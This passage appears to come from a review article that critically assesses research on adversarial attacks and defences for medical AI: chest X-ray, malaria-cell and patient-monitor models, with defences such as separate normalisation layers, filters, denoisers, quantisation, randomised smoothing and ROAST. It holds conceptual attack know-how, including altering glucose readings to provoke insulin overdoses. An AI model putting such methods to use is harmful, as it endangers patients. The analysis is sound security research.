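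The network can partly correct this by learning different values of γ and b, but it must use the same values for both groups. Raising b enough to preserve the faint sign would also let through more of the response to attacked images.

Han and colleagues base their explanation on γ. In a small test network, the layer for attacked images learned a smaller γ as the attack grew stronger, which makes the output less sensitive to changes in the input. The γ for clean images stayed about the same. A shared layer has to use one γ for both kinds of image, so the model also becomes less sensitive to small but useful details in clean images. In their X-ray model with shared layers, the first 35 layers, about 65% of the network, carried roughly the same information, as if the network had become much shallower.

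Their remedy was to double only the normalisation layers and share everything else. At each training step they minimised

L(clean images, clean layers) + L(attacked images, attack layers)

Han and colleagues do not resolve how a hospital would choose which layers to use. A hospital doesn't know which X-rays somebody has altered, so it has to send them all through one set of layers or add a detector to choose between the two. The paper links the model's good accuracy on unaltered X-rays to the clean layers and its robustness to the attack layers, and shows that the model's sensitivity to small changes differs dramatically between them. If a hospital used only the clean layers, an attacker could target those, and much of the robustness might disappear. If it used only the attack layers, accuracy on unaltered X-rays might be lower than the published figures. The paper's accuracy tables don't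 cover either case.

### Accuracy on unaltered scans

Standard adversarial training clearly reduced accuracy on the two smaller collections, and reduced it less on CheXpert. Han and colleagues show these results only in plots, but the supplement to their 2020 preprint gives numbers comparing the ordinary model with the one that has separate layers. The numbers are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

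| Finding on chest X-ray | Ordinary model | Hardened model, separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.798 | 0.853 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.937 | 0.927 |
| Consolidation | 0.918 | 0.936 |
| Pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.865 | 0.791 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.912 | 0.931 |

The ordinary model averaged 0.871 and the hardened one 0.864. On the CT images, the ordinary model scored 0.952 and the hardened one 0.955. On the knee scans, their scores differed by at most 0.003 for every diagnosis.

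Han and colleagues conclude that the ordinary and hardened models did not differ significantly. This means only that chance could easily have produced the differences they saw, and in a small test even large differences can arise by chance. The pneumothorax figures fit a test set with only seven cases, of which the ordinary model found five and the hardened model four. By a standard approximation, seven cases leave an uncertainty of about ±0.17 around the ordinary model's score of 0.865. The apparent loss of 0.074 could be due to chance, or the true loss could be larger. The preprint gives much narrower intervals that do not overlap, but these are hard to reconcile with its p-value of 0.33.

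The strict significance limit of 0.001 did not change the conclusion, since every p-value was at least 0.17, well above even the usual limit of 0.05. To show that hardening reduces performance only slightly, researchers would have to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 0.02, and collect enough cases to rule out a larger loss. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

Both models found every case of pneumonia, but specificity was 72.7% for the ordinary model and 58.8% for the hardened one. At these rates, among 1,000 people without pneumonia, the ordinary model would raise 273 false alarms and the hardened model 412. The difference was also not statistically significant.

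Han and colleagues suggest that the model had too few examples of pneumonia, since only 2.4% of CheXpert images are positive for it. However, the preprint lists 20,656 pneumonia images, or 9.2%. The additional images are probably those with uncertain reports, which they counted as positive for pneumonia. If so, the reports left the diagnosis open for about three-quarters of the model's pneumonia examples.

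Training on random samples of 1% and 10% of CheXpert supported the idea that robust learning needs more data. The model with separate layers improved on most findings as the training set grew. But the model with shared layers did about as well with 19,103 X-rays as with all 191,027 for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pneumothorax.

The external test is better evidence than the 202 X-rays because it is about a hundred times larger. In that test, the hardened model with separate layers performed almost as well as the ordinary one and better than the one with shared layers, but it was slightly worse at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and atelectasis. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in brightness between the two collections. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere faces similar differences, so a small loss of accuracy seems more likely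 than none.

### What radiologists thought of the models' explanations

Hardening may have a benefit besides security. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Six radiologists rated these maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (points clearly to the disease) for 100 images of each kind.

| Scan | Ordinary model | Hardened, shared layers | Hardened, separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
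| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Extra training images alone do not explain the improvement. When Han and colleagues trained X-ray models on images with random noise instead of adversarial changes, one radiologist scored the models' maps 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for maps from adversarially trained models.

The ratings still warrant some caution. All six radiologists co-authored the paper, and even the best average was below 3, the score for a definite but partial match with the disease. One radiologist gave the ordinary model's X-ray maps 1.53, while another gave them 0.13. Han and colleagues also did not test whether the maps help anyone make a correct diagnosis, which they acknowledge is an open question.

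### A small audit of a COVID-19 classifier

In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) tested simpler defences with Nigerian health centres in mind. They trained DenseNet121, another common image network, to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal, then attacked 150 test images with FGSM.

| Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 89.3% |
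| 0.021 | 62.0% |
| 0.043 | 64.0% |
| 0.150 | 43.3% |
| 0.300 | 34.7% |

At a budget of 0.021, accuracy on COVID-19 images fell from 100% to 72%, and on normal images from 78% to 42%.

A sample of 150 images is large enough to show that the attack works. The 95% interval for accuracy under attack runs from 54.2% to 69.8%, while the interval for clean accuracy would be about 83% to 93%. The sample is too small for fine comparisons, though. Each class has only 50 images, so the 72% for COVID-19 could be off by about 12 points in either direction, and the rise from 62% to 64% under a stronger attack is a difference of three images.

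The training set is a bigger weakness. Gabriel and Yusuf used only 600 images from a collection of 85,318, and the model reached 100% accuracy on them, a sign that it may have memorised them. The model is therefore a poor substitute for a commercial product. FGSM is also a weak attack. Finlayson and colleagues used PGD to reduce their chest X-ray model's accuracy to 0% with almost the same perturbation budget.

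At a budget of 0.021, the undefended model scored 61.3%. Gaussian smoothing, a defence that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, lowered the score to 34.7%, about what guessing would achieve. A second defence, a majority vote over five slightly shifted or mirrored copies of each image, scored 72.7%, higher than the undefended model, but needed five predictions per X-ray instead of one. Gabriel and Yusuf also claim that a brief round of adversarial training failed, but give no figure for it.

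Smoothing can do harm because it removes real detail along with the noise. At the one-pixel width used in the study, it shrinks noise that varies independently between pixels to about 28% of its original size, but it also cuts the contrast of a line one pixel wide to about 40%. A model trained without blurred images may then fail on all smoothed images, including those that were not attacked.

Gabriel and Yusuf did not test the filter on unaltered images, so its effect on clean accuracy is unknown. A drop to chance-level accuracy is surprising for such a mild blur and may be due to a programming error. The software function they name blurs along every dimension of its input, so if they gave it a whole batch at once, it would have blended neighbouring patients' X-rays. One result from 150 images is not a good reason to reject smoothing altogether, although an attacker who knows about the filter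 could account for it when designing the attack.

In their audit, Gabriel and Yusuf claim that clinical models may already be failing in this way, because scanner calibration, image compression and poor network connections routinely cause changes as large as 0.021. This doesn't follow, because an attacker chooses the direction of every change so that the effects add up, while most of the effects of random changes of the same size cancel. If all 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image matter equally, an attack has about √50,176, or 224, times the typical effect of random changes. Real artefacts aren't perfectly random and can reduce accuracy, but Gabriel and Yusuf would have had to compress or degrade their test images to measure by how much.

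### A filter for tuberculosis screening

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Chest X-Ray Classification* (Lee, Wong and Ebadi, 2026) compared adversarial training with a filter that rejects suspicious X-rays. The models classified X-rays as healthy, tuberculosis or COVID-19. On the larger of two test sets, their accuracy on unaltered X-rays ranged from 96.2% to 98.8%.

Some of that accuracy may come from recognising an image's source rather than signs of disease, because nearly all the COVID-19 images came from a collection that supplied no healthy or tuberculosis images. Lee and colleagues cropped the images to the lungs, which removes text labels and other clues at the edges. Cropping reduced the number of healthy people one model labelled as having COVID-19 from 41 to 3, but it cannot remove differences in contrast or equipment within the lung area.

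The filter, called a multivariate Gaussian model, uses the list of numbers z that the network produces just before its answer. From clean training images it learns the average list m and a matrix S, which records how the numbers vary together. For a new X-ray it calculates

distance² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

and refuses to classify the image if the distance is too large. Dividing by the normal variation in this way makes an unusual combination of numbers stand out, even when each number on its own looks ordinary.

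The results below are for ResNet-50, which had a clean accuracy of 96.7%, under white-box PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.02.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 47.2% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 39.6% |
| TRADES | 41.1% |
| Filter | 96.9% of the images it accepted |

The 96.9% covers only images that passed the filter, as Lee and colleagues explain, so it is not robust accuracy. This is why ResNet-50 has exactly the same score under all eight attack settings. A filter that rejected every attacked image and half the unattacked ones could have produced the same figure. The filter's main drawback for a screening programme is the share of unattacked X-rays it rejects, which Lee and colleagues do not report. If it rejected 5% of them, a campaign as large as Manila's would have to repeat or manually read about 737 X-rays. They call the filter computationally efficient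 but give no timings.

The filter must also have accepted some damaging images, because one multi-step attack reduced the accuracy of a small network called MobileNet from 98.5% to 76.0% even with the filter. Lee and colleagues did not test a defence-aware attack, in which an attacker who knows m and S could look for a change that gives the wrong diagnosis while keeping the distance small.

The comparison probably underrates adversarial training. Training against PGD should make a model more robust to PGD, but here it did worse than no defence. Lee and colleagues had frozen most of each network's layers when they first adapted it to X-rays. If they kept those layers frozen during adversarial training, the model could learn few new robust features. They attribute the result to the usual trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, but do not report the clean accuracy of the adversarially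 trained models.

The paper's attack results were also odd. On the smaller test set, one step of FGSM reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.5%, while 20 steps of the same attack left it at 53.5%. Extra steps within the same perturbation budget should do at least as much damage, so the multi-step attack was probably not working properly.

### A denoiser that works for only one model

Cleaning an image is more convenient than refusing it because the patient gets an answer straight away. In *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022) trained a network to remove adversarial noise from chest X-rays before they were passed to a classifier. They compared two ways to train it. One made the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel, and the other made the classifier's internal scores for the two images match.

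They tested the denoiser with VGG-19, the classifier that had guided its training, and with COVID-Net, another classifier for the same task. The attacks were FGSM and PGD, both designed against VGG-19.

| Input | VGG-19 | COVID-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, no denoiser | 91% | 87% |
| Attacked, no denoiser | 8% | 64–67% |
| Attacked, denoiser trained on pixels | 8% | 64% |
| Attacked, denoiser trained on scores | 82% | 33% |

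Training the denoiser to match pixels did not help, probably because the noise is so faint that an almost perfect copy of the image still contains it. Training it to match scores worked well for VGG-19 but halved the accuracy of COVID-Net, which then recognised no COVID-19 cases. The denoiser had learned to produce images that suited VGG-19, and these caused COVID-Net to make more errors than the attack itself did.

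This undermines the main attraction of a denoiser, which is that a hospital can add it without retraining its classifier. If the hospital later replaced the classifier, it would need a new denoiser too. Kansal and colleagues do not report accuracy on unaltered X-rays after denoising, or how long denoising takes. They also did not account for the denoiser when generating their attacks, so an attacker who did might do much better against VGG-19.

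### Stronger attacks and more realistic labels

Such gaps are common. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies on the subject published since 2018. Each used only one collection of X-rays, and nine tested only one type of network. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks but ran them with few steps and small budgets. Only two examined a defence that the reviewers considered strong.

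In tests on three X-ray collections, seven models and 18 diseases, robustness varied greatly between collections and between models, and some models resisted attack fairly well. The finding that unprotected X-ray models can fail badly is reliable, because stronger attacks would only make the reported failures worse. How badly a particular product would fail is much less certain. The filter and the denoiser gave good results, but they have not yet been tested against an attack designed to get around them.

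Han and colleagues' comparison of clean accuracy involves no attack, so weak attacks cannot affect it. Their evidence on robustness is more limited. They trained against perturbations of up to 0.005, a quarter of the limit Lee and colleagues used, and a proper test of robustness would attack the same layers that produced the clean results.

Labels are a separate problem because an X-ray can show several diseases at once, and radiologists often disagree about which ones. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore propose k-accuracy, which counts how many of a model's k most likely diseases are also among the experts' k most likely. If the experts list three diseases, an attack that only changes their order leaves the model's score at three out of three, while an attack that replaces one with a disease the experts did not list lowers it to two. Ghamizi and colleagues also argue that an error matters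 less when the two diseases need similar treatment.

Han and colleagues come closest to this standard, since their X-ray models could report several findings at once and three radiologists agreed on the test diagnoses. The tuberculosis and COVID-19 studies gave each X-ray exactly one of three labels, although a patient can have more than one lung disease. Ghamizi and colleagues argue that models with many labels are easier to attack, which would make the three-label results too optimistic. However, the evidence is mixed. An earlier study they cite found that PGD succeeded more than 99% of the time regardless of the number of labels, and that models with more labels were, if anything, slightly harder to fool.

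Neither of the 2026 studies used separate normalisation layers, so they do not confirm or contradict Han and colleagues' main result. A convincing replication would need hundreds of confirmed cases of each disease, and would measure clean accuracy and accuracy under attack through the same layers.

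## Malaria diagnosis on slow, portable hardware

Malaria screening often has to run on a phone or a cheap portable device, where even modest extra computing can be a problem, so developers compress their models to fit. An audit published in May 2026 found that compression did not protect models against attacks, although some researchers had hoped it would. One compressed model seemed to resist a weak attack but got every image wrong under a stronger one. A defence with a mathematical guarantee could take minutes or hours per blood cell on this kind of hardware. The evidence comes from recorded images, not from devices in clinics.

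### Why field microscopy needs small models

The standard test for malaria is to stain a blood smear and look for parasites under a microscope. *MalariaNet* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that each examination takes 20 to 30 minutes and that trained microscopists are critically scarce where the disease is common. Software could read photographs taken through the microscope instead, but many clinics have no reliable internet connection, so the model has to run on a device at the clinic. *Deep Learning Based Automatic Malaria Parasite Detection from Blood Smear* describes a phone app that works offline. *Deep Machine Learning Model Trade-Offs for Malaria Elimination in Resource-Constrained Locations* points out that such a model has to share the phone's memory with other programs, and it must not use too much energy.

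Some devices are much weaker than phones. Hou and colleagues ran a tiny network on a type of processor that costs less than $10 and has 1 MB of working memory. The network took 816 milliseconds to classify one cell.

A patient's result depends on many cells. The public collection that Hou and colleagues used contains 27,558 pictures of single red blood cells from about 200 patients, or roughly 138 cells per patient. For 138 cells, a model that needs 0.1 seconds per cell takes about 14 seconds, and the tiny network takes almost two minutes.

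### How 8-bit quantisation works

A neural network normally stores each number in 32 bits. Quantisation replaces it with a whole number from −128 to 127, which needs only 8 bits. For a set of values x, the usual method calculates

S = (largest x − smallest x) / 255

Z = round(−128 − smallest x / S)

q = round(x / S + Z)

Here S is the size of one step, Z is the whole number that represents zero, and q is the stored value. The device recovers an approximate value with x ≈ S · (q − Z).

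If the values in one layer run from −1.00 to 1.55, then S is 2.55/255 = 0.01 and Z is −28. The value 0.237 becomes round(23.7 − 28) = −4, which converts back to 0.24. The error is 0.003, and the most that rounding can cause is half a step, here 0.005.

Rounding can remove an attacker's change to a value, but it can also enlarge it. If an attacker raises 0.237 to 0.239, the stored value is still −4 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it to 0.246 instead, the stored value becomes −3, which converts back to 0.25, making the change slightly larger. A network contains so many values that some always lie close to a rounding boundary.

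### What compression saved and what it cost

Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, trained MobileNetV3, ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny on the same 27,558 cell images. MobileNetV3 is a convolutional network designed for phones. The other two are transformers, which compare patches of an image with one another. ViT-Tiny compares every patch with every other, while Swin-Tiny compares patches within small windows. An earlier comparison, *Multiclass malaria parasite recognition based on transformer models*, found that a Swin network was the most accurate on malaria cells and a MobileNet was the fastest.

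| Model | Size | Latency per cell | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, full precision | 6.21 MB | 11.69 ms | 96.26% |
| MobileNetV3, quantised | 6.21 MB | 11.06 ms | 96.26% |
| Swin-Tiny, full precision | 110.14 MB | 104.15 ms | 98.01% |
| Swin-Tiny, quantised | 27.89 MB | 103.46 ms | 97.90% |

Quantisation made Swin-Tiny almost four times smaller but less than 1% faster, with no measurable effect on accuracy. Hasan and colleagues give the quantised model's accuracy as 97.90% in their text and 98.04% in a table, a difference of about six test images.

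Hasan and colleagues quantised only the linear layers. MobileNetV3 consists mostly of convolutions, so quantisation did not reduce its size and left the model practically unchanged.

They measured latency on an ordinary four-core computer processor, not a phone. A phone with special circuits for 8-bit arithmetic might gain more speed from quantisation, and a weak phone might be slower throughout. Their working memory figure of 0.01 MB is not credible, because a single input image at full precision takes 0.6 MB.

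The clean accuracies are probably a little too high, because a random split puts cells from the same patient in both the training and test sets, and those cells share the same stain, lighting and focus. When Hou and colleagues kept each patient's cells in the same set, their network's accuracy fell from 97.06% to 95.61%. That drop was about the size of the variation between training runs, but all eight networks they tried lost accuracy. Large networks pretrained on everyday photographs lost less than half a percentage point, and Hasan and colleagues' networks were also pretrained this way.

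Testing on smears from another laboratory reduced accuracy far more than quantisation did. Hou and colleagues' network had a sensitivity of 74.0% and a specificity of 82.7% on these smears, which contained the same parasite species, compared with 93.9% and 97.4% on the original collection.

### Three attacks on the compressed model

Hasan and colleagues attacked the networks in three ways, using only images that the full-precision model had classified correctly before the attack. The percentages below are shares of those images.

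| Attack | What the attacker has | Swin-Tiny, full precision | Swin-Tiny, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | The model's weights | 15% | 68% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The model's weights | Not stated | 0% |
| Transfer from MobileNetV3 | Similar training images, but not the model | 82% | 81% |

Hasan and colleagues attribute the apparently strong protection against FGSM to gradient masking caused by the rounding. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) gives the same explanation for quantised networks in general.

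However, this explanation doesn't fit the pseudocode, which calculates the FGSM gradient from the full-precision model and then tests both versions on the same altered image. Rounding could not have hidden the gradient, because the attack never used the rounded model's gradient. If the code followed the pseudocode, the 53-point gap means that the two versions reacted very differently to identical images, which is odd because their internal signals are almost the same. ViT-Tiny showed no such gap.

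Other work also suggests the gap is an artefact. *AERIAL* (2026) tested 8-bit models that classify brain-wave recordings. Under direct attack, the full-precision model was 22.83% accurate, and the two quantised versions were 22.57% and 22.52% accurate. Attacks built on one version worked almost as well on another.

PGD removed the apparent protection. With a budget of 0.03, or about eight grey levels, it reduced the accuracy of MobileNetV3, ViT-Tiny and the quantised Swin-Tiny to 0%. The result was the same whichever model supplied the gradients. Every image altered using gradients from the full-precision version also fooled the quantised one.

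White-box attacks are more plausible against an offline app than against a hospital server, because the app stores its model on the phone. Someone who copies the model file can convert its 8-bit numbers back with the formula above and calculate gradients as usual. They would still need to alter the photographs between the camera and the model.

Most of the images altered to fool MobileNetV3 did not fool Swin-Tiny, even with a budget of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. The full-precision version resisted them just as well, so quantisation was not the reason. Hasan and colleagues credit the difference between the two architectures, so the protection depends on the attacker guessing the architecture wrongly. Transfer attacks did far more damage in the tests by Finlayson and colleagues, whose substitute models had the same architecture as their targets. Swin-Tiny would not be hard to guess or obtain,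 since anyone can download a quantised version for portable devices, *Swin Tiny optimized for Arm-based Edge Linux*.

Some evidence suggests that quantisation helps slightly against certain attacks. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites a study in which 8-bit networks on portable hardware resisted some query-based attacks better than full-precision networks, but that study used only attacks designed for ordinary networks. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that 2-bit and 4-bit networks were better at resisting very small pixel changes but not adversarial patches. A stain or mark on the slide might work like a patch, but Hasan and colleagues did not test one.

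Hasan and colleagues did not test any defence. They argue that adversarial training needs too much computing for a portable device, but a developer would do it on a server and quantise the model afterwards. The loss of accuracy is a more serious concern. They imagine a hardened model whose accuracy falls from 98% to 92%. If errors were equally common in infected and uninfected cells, the model would wrongly flag about 11 of a healthy patient's 138 cells instead of 3, and an infection with few parasites would be hard to tell apart from these false alarms.

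### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the image smaller than a certain radius can alter the winner:

R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The malaria task has only two classes, so p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.25 and 99% of noisy copies get the answer "infected", then R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

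The proof is based on the classifier that is easiest to attack, which Cohen and colleagues showed has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For this classifier, moving the image by 0.25, or one standard deviation of the noise, lowers the share of copies labelled "infected" from 99% to about 91%. The share reaches 50% only when the image has moved by 0.58. Any other classifier with the same 99% share resists at least as well, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the network's design or on which attacks have been tried.

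The radius limits the total change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values. This is much stricter than a budget for each value. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 0.03 gives a total of about 11.6. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.58 covers the change only when that amount is less than 0.0015, or about four-tenths of a grey level. Smoothing at this noise level therefore could not guarantee a correct answer against the PGD attack in the malaria audit, however many copies the device classified.

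More noise gives a larger radius but lowers clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet photographs and obtained these results:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Radius | Correct with this radius guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Malaria cell images fall into two classes instead of a thousand, so the loss of accuracy might be smaller. But a parasite can be a faint dot a few pixels wide, and the noise added by smoothing could easily hide it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions of smoothing that achieve larger certified radii by adding adversarial training, as well as papers that report negative results for smoothing.

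### How long smoothing would take

A device can't compute p_A exactly, so it must estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues normally used 100,000 copies, plus 100 to pick the likely top class, and allowed a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong. On the audit's processor, running 100,000 copies one after another would take about 18 minutes per cell with MobileNetV3 and 2.9 hours with Swin-Tiny. For a patient with 138 cells, that comes to about 42 hours with MobileNetV3 and more than 16 days with Swin-Tiny.

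Using fewer copies reduces the running time proportionally. With n copies, the largest guaranteed radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)), reached when every copy gets the same answer.

| Copies | MobileNetV3, per cell | Swin-Tiny, per cell | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 11 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 1.8 minutes | 17 minutes | 3.20σ |
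| 100,000 | 18 minutes | 2.9 hours | 3.81σ |

The chance that a stated radius is wrong is 0.1% in every row. With fewer copies, the guarantee covers smaller changes, and the system more often declines to answer because the vote is too close. On ordinary ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, it declined 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause refusals by changing an image just enough to split the vote, which would leave a microscopist with more cells to check by eye.

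Hasan and colleagues reject smoothing because classifying 100 copies of each image would take Swin-Tiny 10 seconds. At that rate, 138 cells would take about 24 minutes, which is as long as it takes to examine the smear by hand. Smoothing with MobileNetV3 would take two and a half minutes per patient, which many clinics could probably accept. Hou and colleagues' network would need about three hours on the processor they used.

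Batching, or processing many copies at once, saves time without reducing certainty. Cohen and colleagues certified an ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies in 110 seconds on a graphics card, or 1.1 milliseconds per copy. An ordinary processor has less spare capacity. Swin-Tiny does about 77 times as much arithmetic per image as MobileNetV3 but takes only nine times as long, so MobileNetV3 is probably using the processor inefficiently. If batching let MobileNetV3 calculate at Swin-Tiny's rate, 100,000 copies would take about 2.2 minutes instead of 18. Even at this optimistic rate, a patient's 138 cells would take five hours. A clinic could save more time by smoothing only the images that look suspicious.

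### Are small models harder to harden?

Adversarial training avoids these delays, but it may not work equally well on every network. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) adversarially trained five networks on 2,637 photographs of skin lesions, using PGD with a budget of 2/255. They tested the networks at twice that budget on 660 other photographs. The last column shows accuracy under a self-tuning version of PGD included in AutoAttack.

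| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, hardened | Hardened, under FGSM | Hardened, under tuned PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.73% | 82.27% | 81.21% | 73.79% |
| DenseNet121 | 89.55% | 70.15% | 85.61% | 46.97% |
| ResNet-50 | 88.94% | 60.15% | 82.73% | 27.88% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.03% | 46.52% | 80.76% | 7.42% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.15% | 70.15% | 66.36% | 0.15% |

Neethunath and colleagues conclude that networks designed for phones, such as MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2, are exceptionally difficult to defend. They suspect the cause is depthwise convolutions, which reduce computation by filtering each channel of the image separately. But ConvNeXt also uses them, so they can't be the whole explanation. Size does not explain the ranking either, because DenseNet121 has about a third as many weights as ResNet-50 and did much better.

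Something probably went wrong in the training or the testing. Three of the hardened networks were more accurate under FGSM than on unaltered images, and EfficientNet-B2's clean accuracy was lower than labelling every lesion benign would have achieved. Batch normalisation could produce this pattern. If adversarial training uses only attacked images, the network's stored averages fit those images better than clean ones. ConvNeXt, the only network that kept most of its clean accuracy, normally uses a kind of normalisation without stored averages. Each network was also trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

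Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, came to almost the opposite conclusion. They compared a simple five-layer network with ResNets of 8 to 50 layers, all with similar clean accuracy. Without hardening, the five-layer network kept 88.37% accuracy on chest X-rays under PGD, while ResNet-50 kept 0.83%. This gap is larger than typical because they reported the attack strength at which the most and least robust networks differed most.

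They then adversarially trained the ResNets, but not the five-layer network. These are the accuracies under PGD:

| Images | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 82.14% | 74.05% | 72.96% | 61.11% |
| Skin photographs | 82.37% | 74.49% | 80.01% | 74.92% |
| Retinal scans | 47.28% | 62.56% | 57.06% | 67.95% |

The shallowest network did best on X-rays and skin photographs, but the deepest did best on retinal scans. The retinal collection was by far the largest, with 84,495 images compared with 5,863 X-rays, so a deep network may need more data before hardening works well. The retinal task also had four classes instead of two, which could have favoured the deeper network.

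Rodriguez and colleagues advise medical users who can't harden a model to choose the smallest one that is accurate enough. This could mislead someone choosing a model for a phone, because the "simple" network in their study has few layers but wide filters. Based on their description, it has about 8.5 million weights, or 34 MB at full precision, which is more than five times the size of MobileNetV3.

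Neither study used blood cells or quantised models, so it is unclear whether MobileNetV3 or Swin-Tiny would be easier to harden for malaria. If only Swin-Tiny, the larger network, could be hardened, the extra delay would be small. On the audit's processor, it would need about 14 seconds for a patient's 138 cells, compared with 1.5 seconds for MobileNetV3. Memory and battery life would probably matter more than this delay.

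## Screening the data that patient monitors send

Patient monitors send new readings every few minutes or hours, and an attacker who alters those readings can mislead the model that uses them. A screening detector can defend against this by checking each reading first and holding back anything suspicious. This leaves the prediction model unchanged but adds false alarms, repeat measurements and delay. A recent training method called ROAST helps such detectors catch more attacks, but most of their alarms would probably still be false, and nobody has tested ROAST against an attacker who knows about the detector. The evidence comes from recorded patient data and simulated attacks.

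### From sensor to treatment

*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how glucose readings are used to set insulin doses for a person with type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading to a phone app, which forwards it to a server. A detector on the server screens the reading before it reaches the prediction model. If the reading passes, the model forecasts glucose 30 and 60 minutes ahead, the app calculates an insulin dose, the patient approves it and a pump delivers it. If the detector flags the reading, the patient may check it or the sensor may measure again.

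The attacker wants the patient to take too much insulin. If the app receives a high glucose reading when the true level is normal or low, the dose it recommends could put the patient in a coma or kill them. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that covered only glucose, reports that many glucose sensors send unencrypted readings over Bluetooth. The altered values stay within the range a living patient could have, so a simple check for impossible readings would miss them.

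The 2026 study added two intensive-care tasks, predicting death and predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These predictions would normally prompt staff to act rather than control a pump directly.

| Data set | Prediction | Patients profiled | Readings | What the attacker changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | Blood glucose | 12 | About every 5 minutes | Glucose, to 125–499 mg/dL when fasting or 180–499 after a meal |
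| MIMIC | Death | 13,000 | Irregular | Pacemaker rate, to 150–200 beats per minute |
| PhysioNet CinC | Sepsis | 40,336 | Hourly | Heart rate, to 120–140 beats per minute |

Most intensive-care patients have no pacemaker, so the MIMIC attack covers a narrow case.

### How ROAST trains a detector

A detector learns the pattern of normal readings and flags those that differ, but what is normal varies between patients. One patient in the glucose data often had readings above 130 mg/dL without any attack. A detector trained on all 12 patients treated high readings as normal and missed many of the false ones attributed to this patient. It caught a larger share of the false readings for a patient with steadier glucose.

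ROAST's answer is to train the detector only on patients whose data are hard to attack. It has six steps:

1. Simulate attacks on every patient. The black-box attack, URET, tries random combinations of permitted changes. The white-box attack is FGSM.
2. Score each altered reading as S × (altered value − original value)², where S is a weight for that vital sign. Raising glucose from 110 to 180 gives 4,900 × S, while raising it from 150 to 180 gives 900 × S.
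3. Join each patient's scores into a profile over time.
4. Group patients with similar profiles, using a distance measure that allows for similar events at different times. Split them into two groups, and use the attack's success rate on a few patients to decide which group is less susceptible.
5. Discard the more susceptible group's data.
6. Add attacked versions of the remaining patients' readings to the training data.

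The last step is meant to limit false alarms. A detector trained only on steady patients would accept a very narrow range of readings as normal and would flag many genuine ones. Including attacked readings that lie just outside the normal range, such as 110 mg/dL raised to 125, slightly widens the range the detector accepts. Elnawawy and colleagues argue that this range is still narrower than it would be if the detector were trained on all patients.

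Attacks misled the model more easily for some patients than for others. In one group of six patients in the 2025 study, attack success rates ranged from 67.4% to 100% for fasting readings and from 44.2% to 97.9% for readings after meals.

The attacker changes only one vital sign in each data set, so S multiplies every patient's scores by the same number and can't affect which patients resemble one another. It therefore matters less that no clinician set the weights in either study and that ROAST takes S from a regression model.

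### Gains in recall and training time

Elnawawy and colleagues tested ROAST with three detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector flags a reading that lies far from the seven most similar readings in its training data. One-Class SVM draws a boundary around the training data and flags readings outside it. MAD-GAN uses two neural networks to learn what realistic sequences of readings look like, and flags sequences that don't fit.

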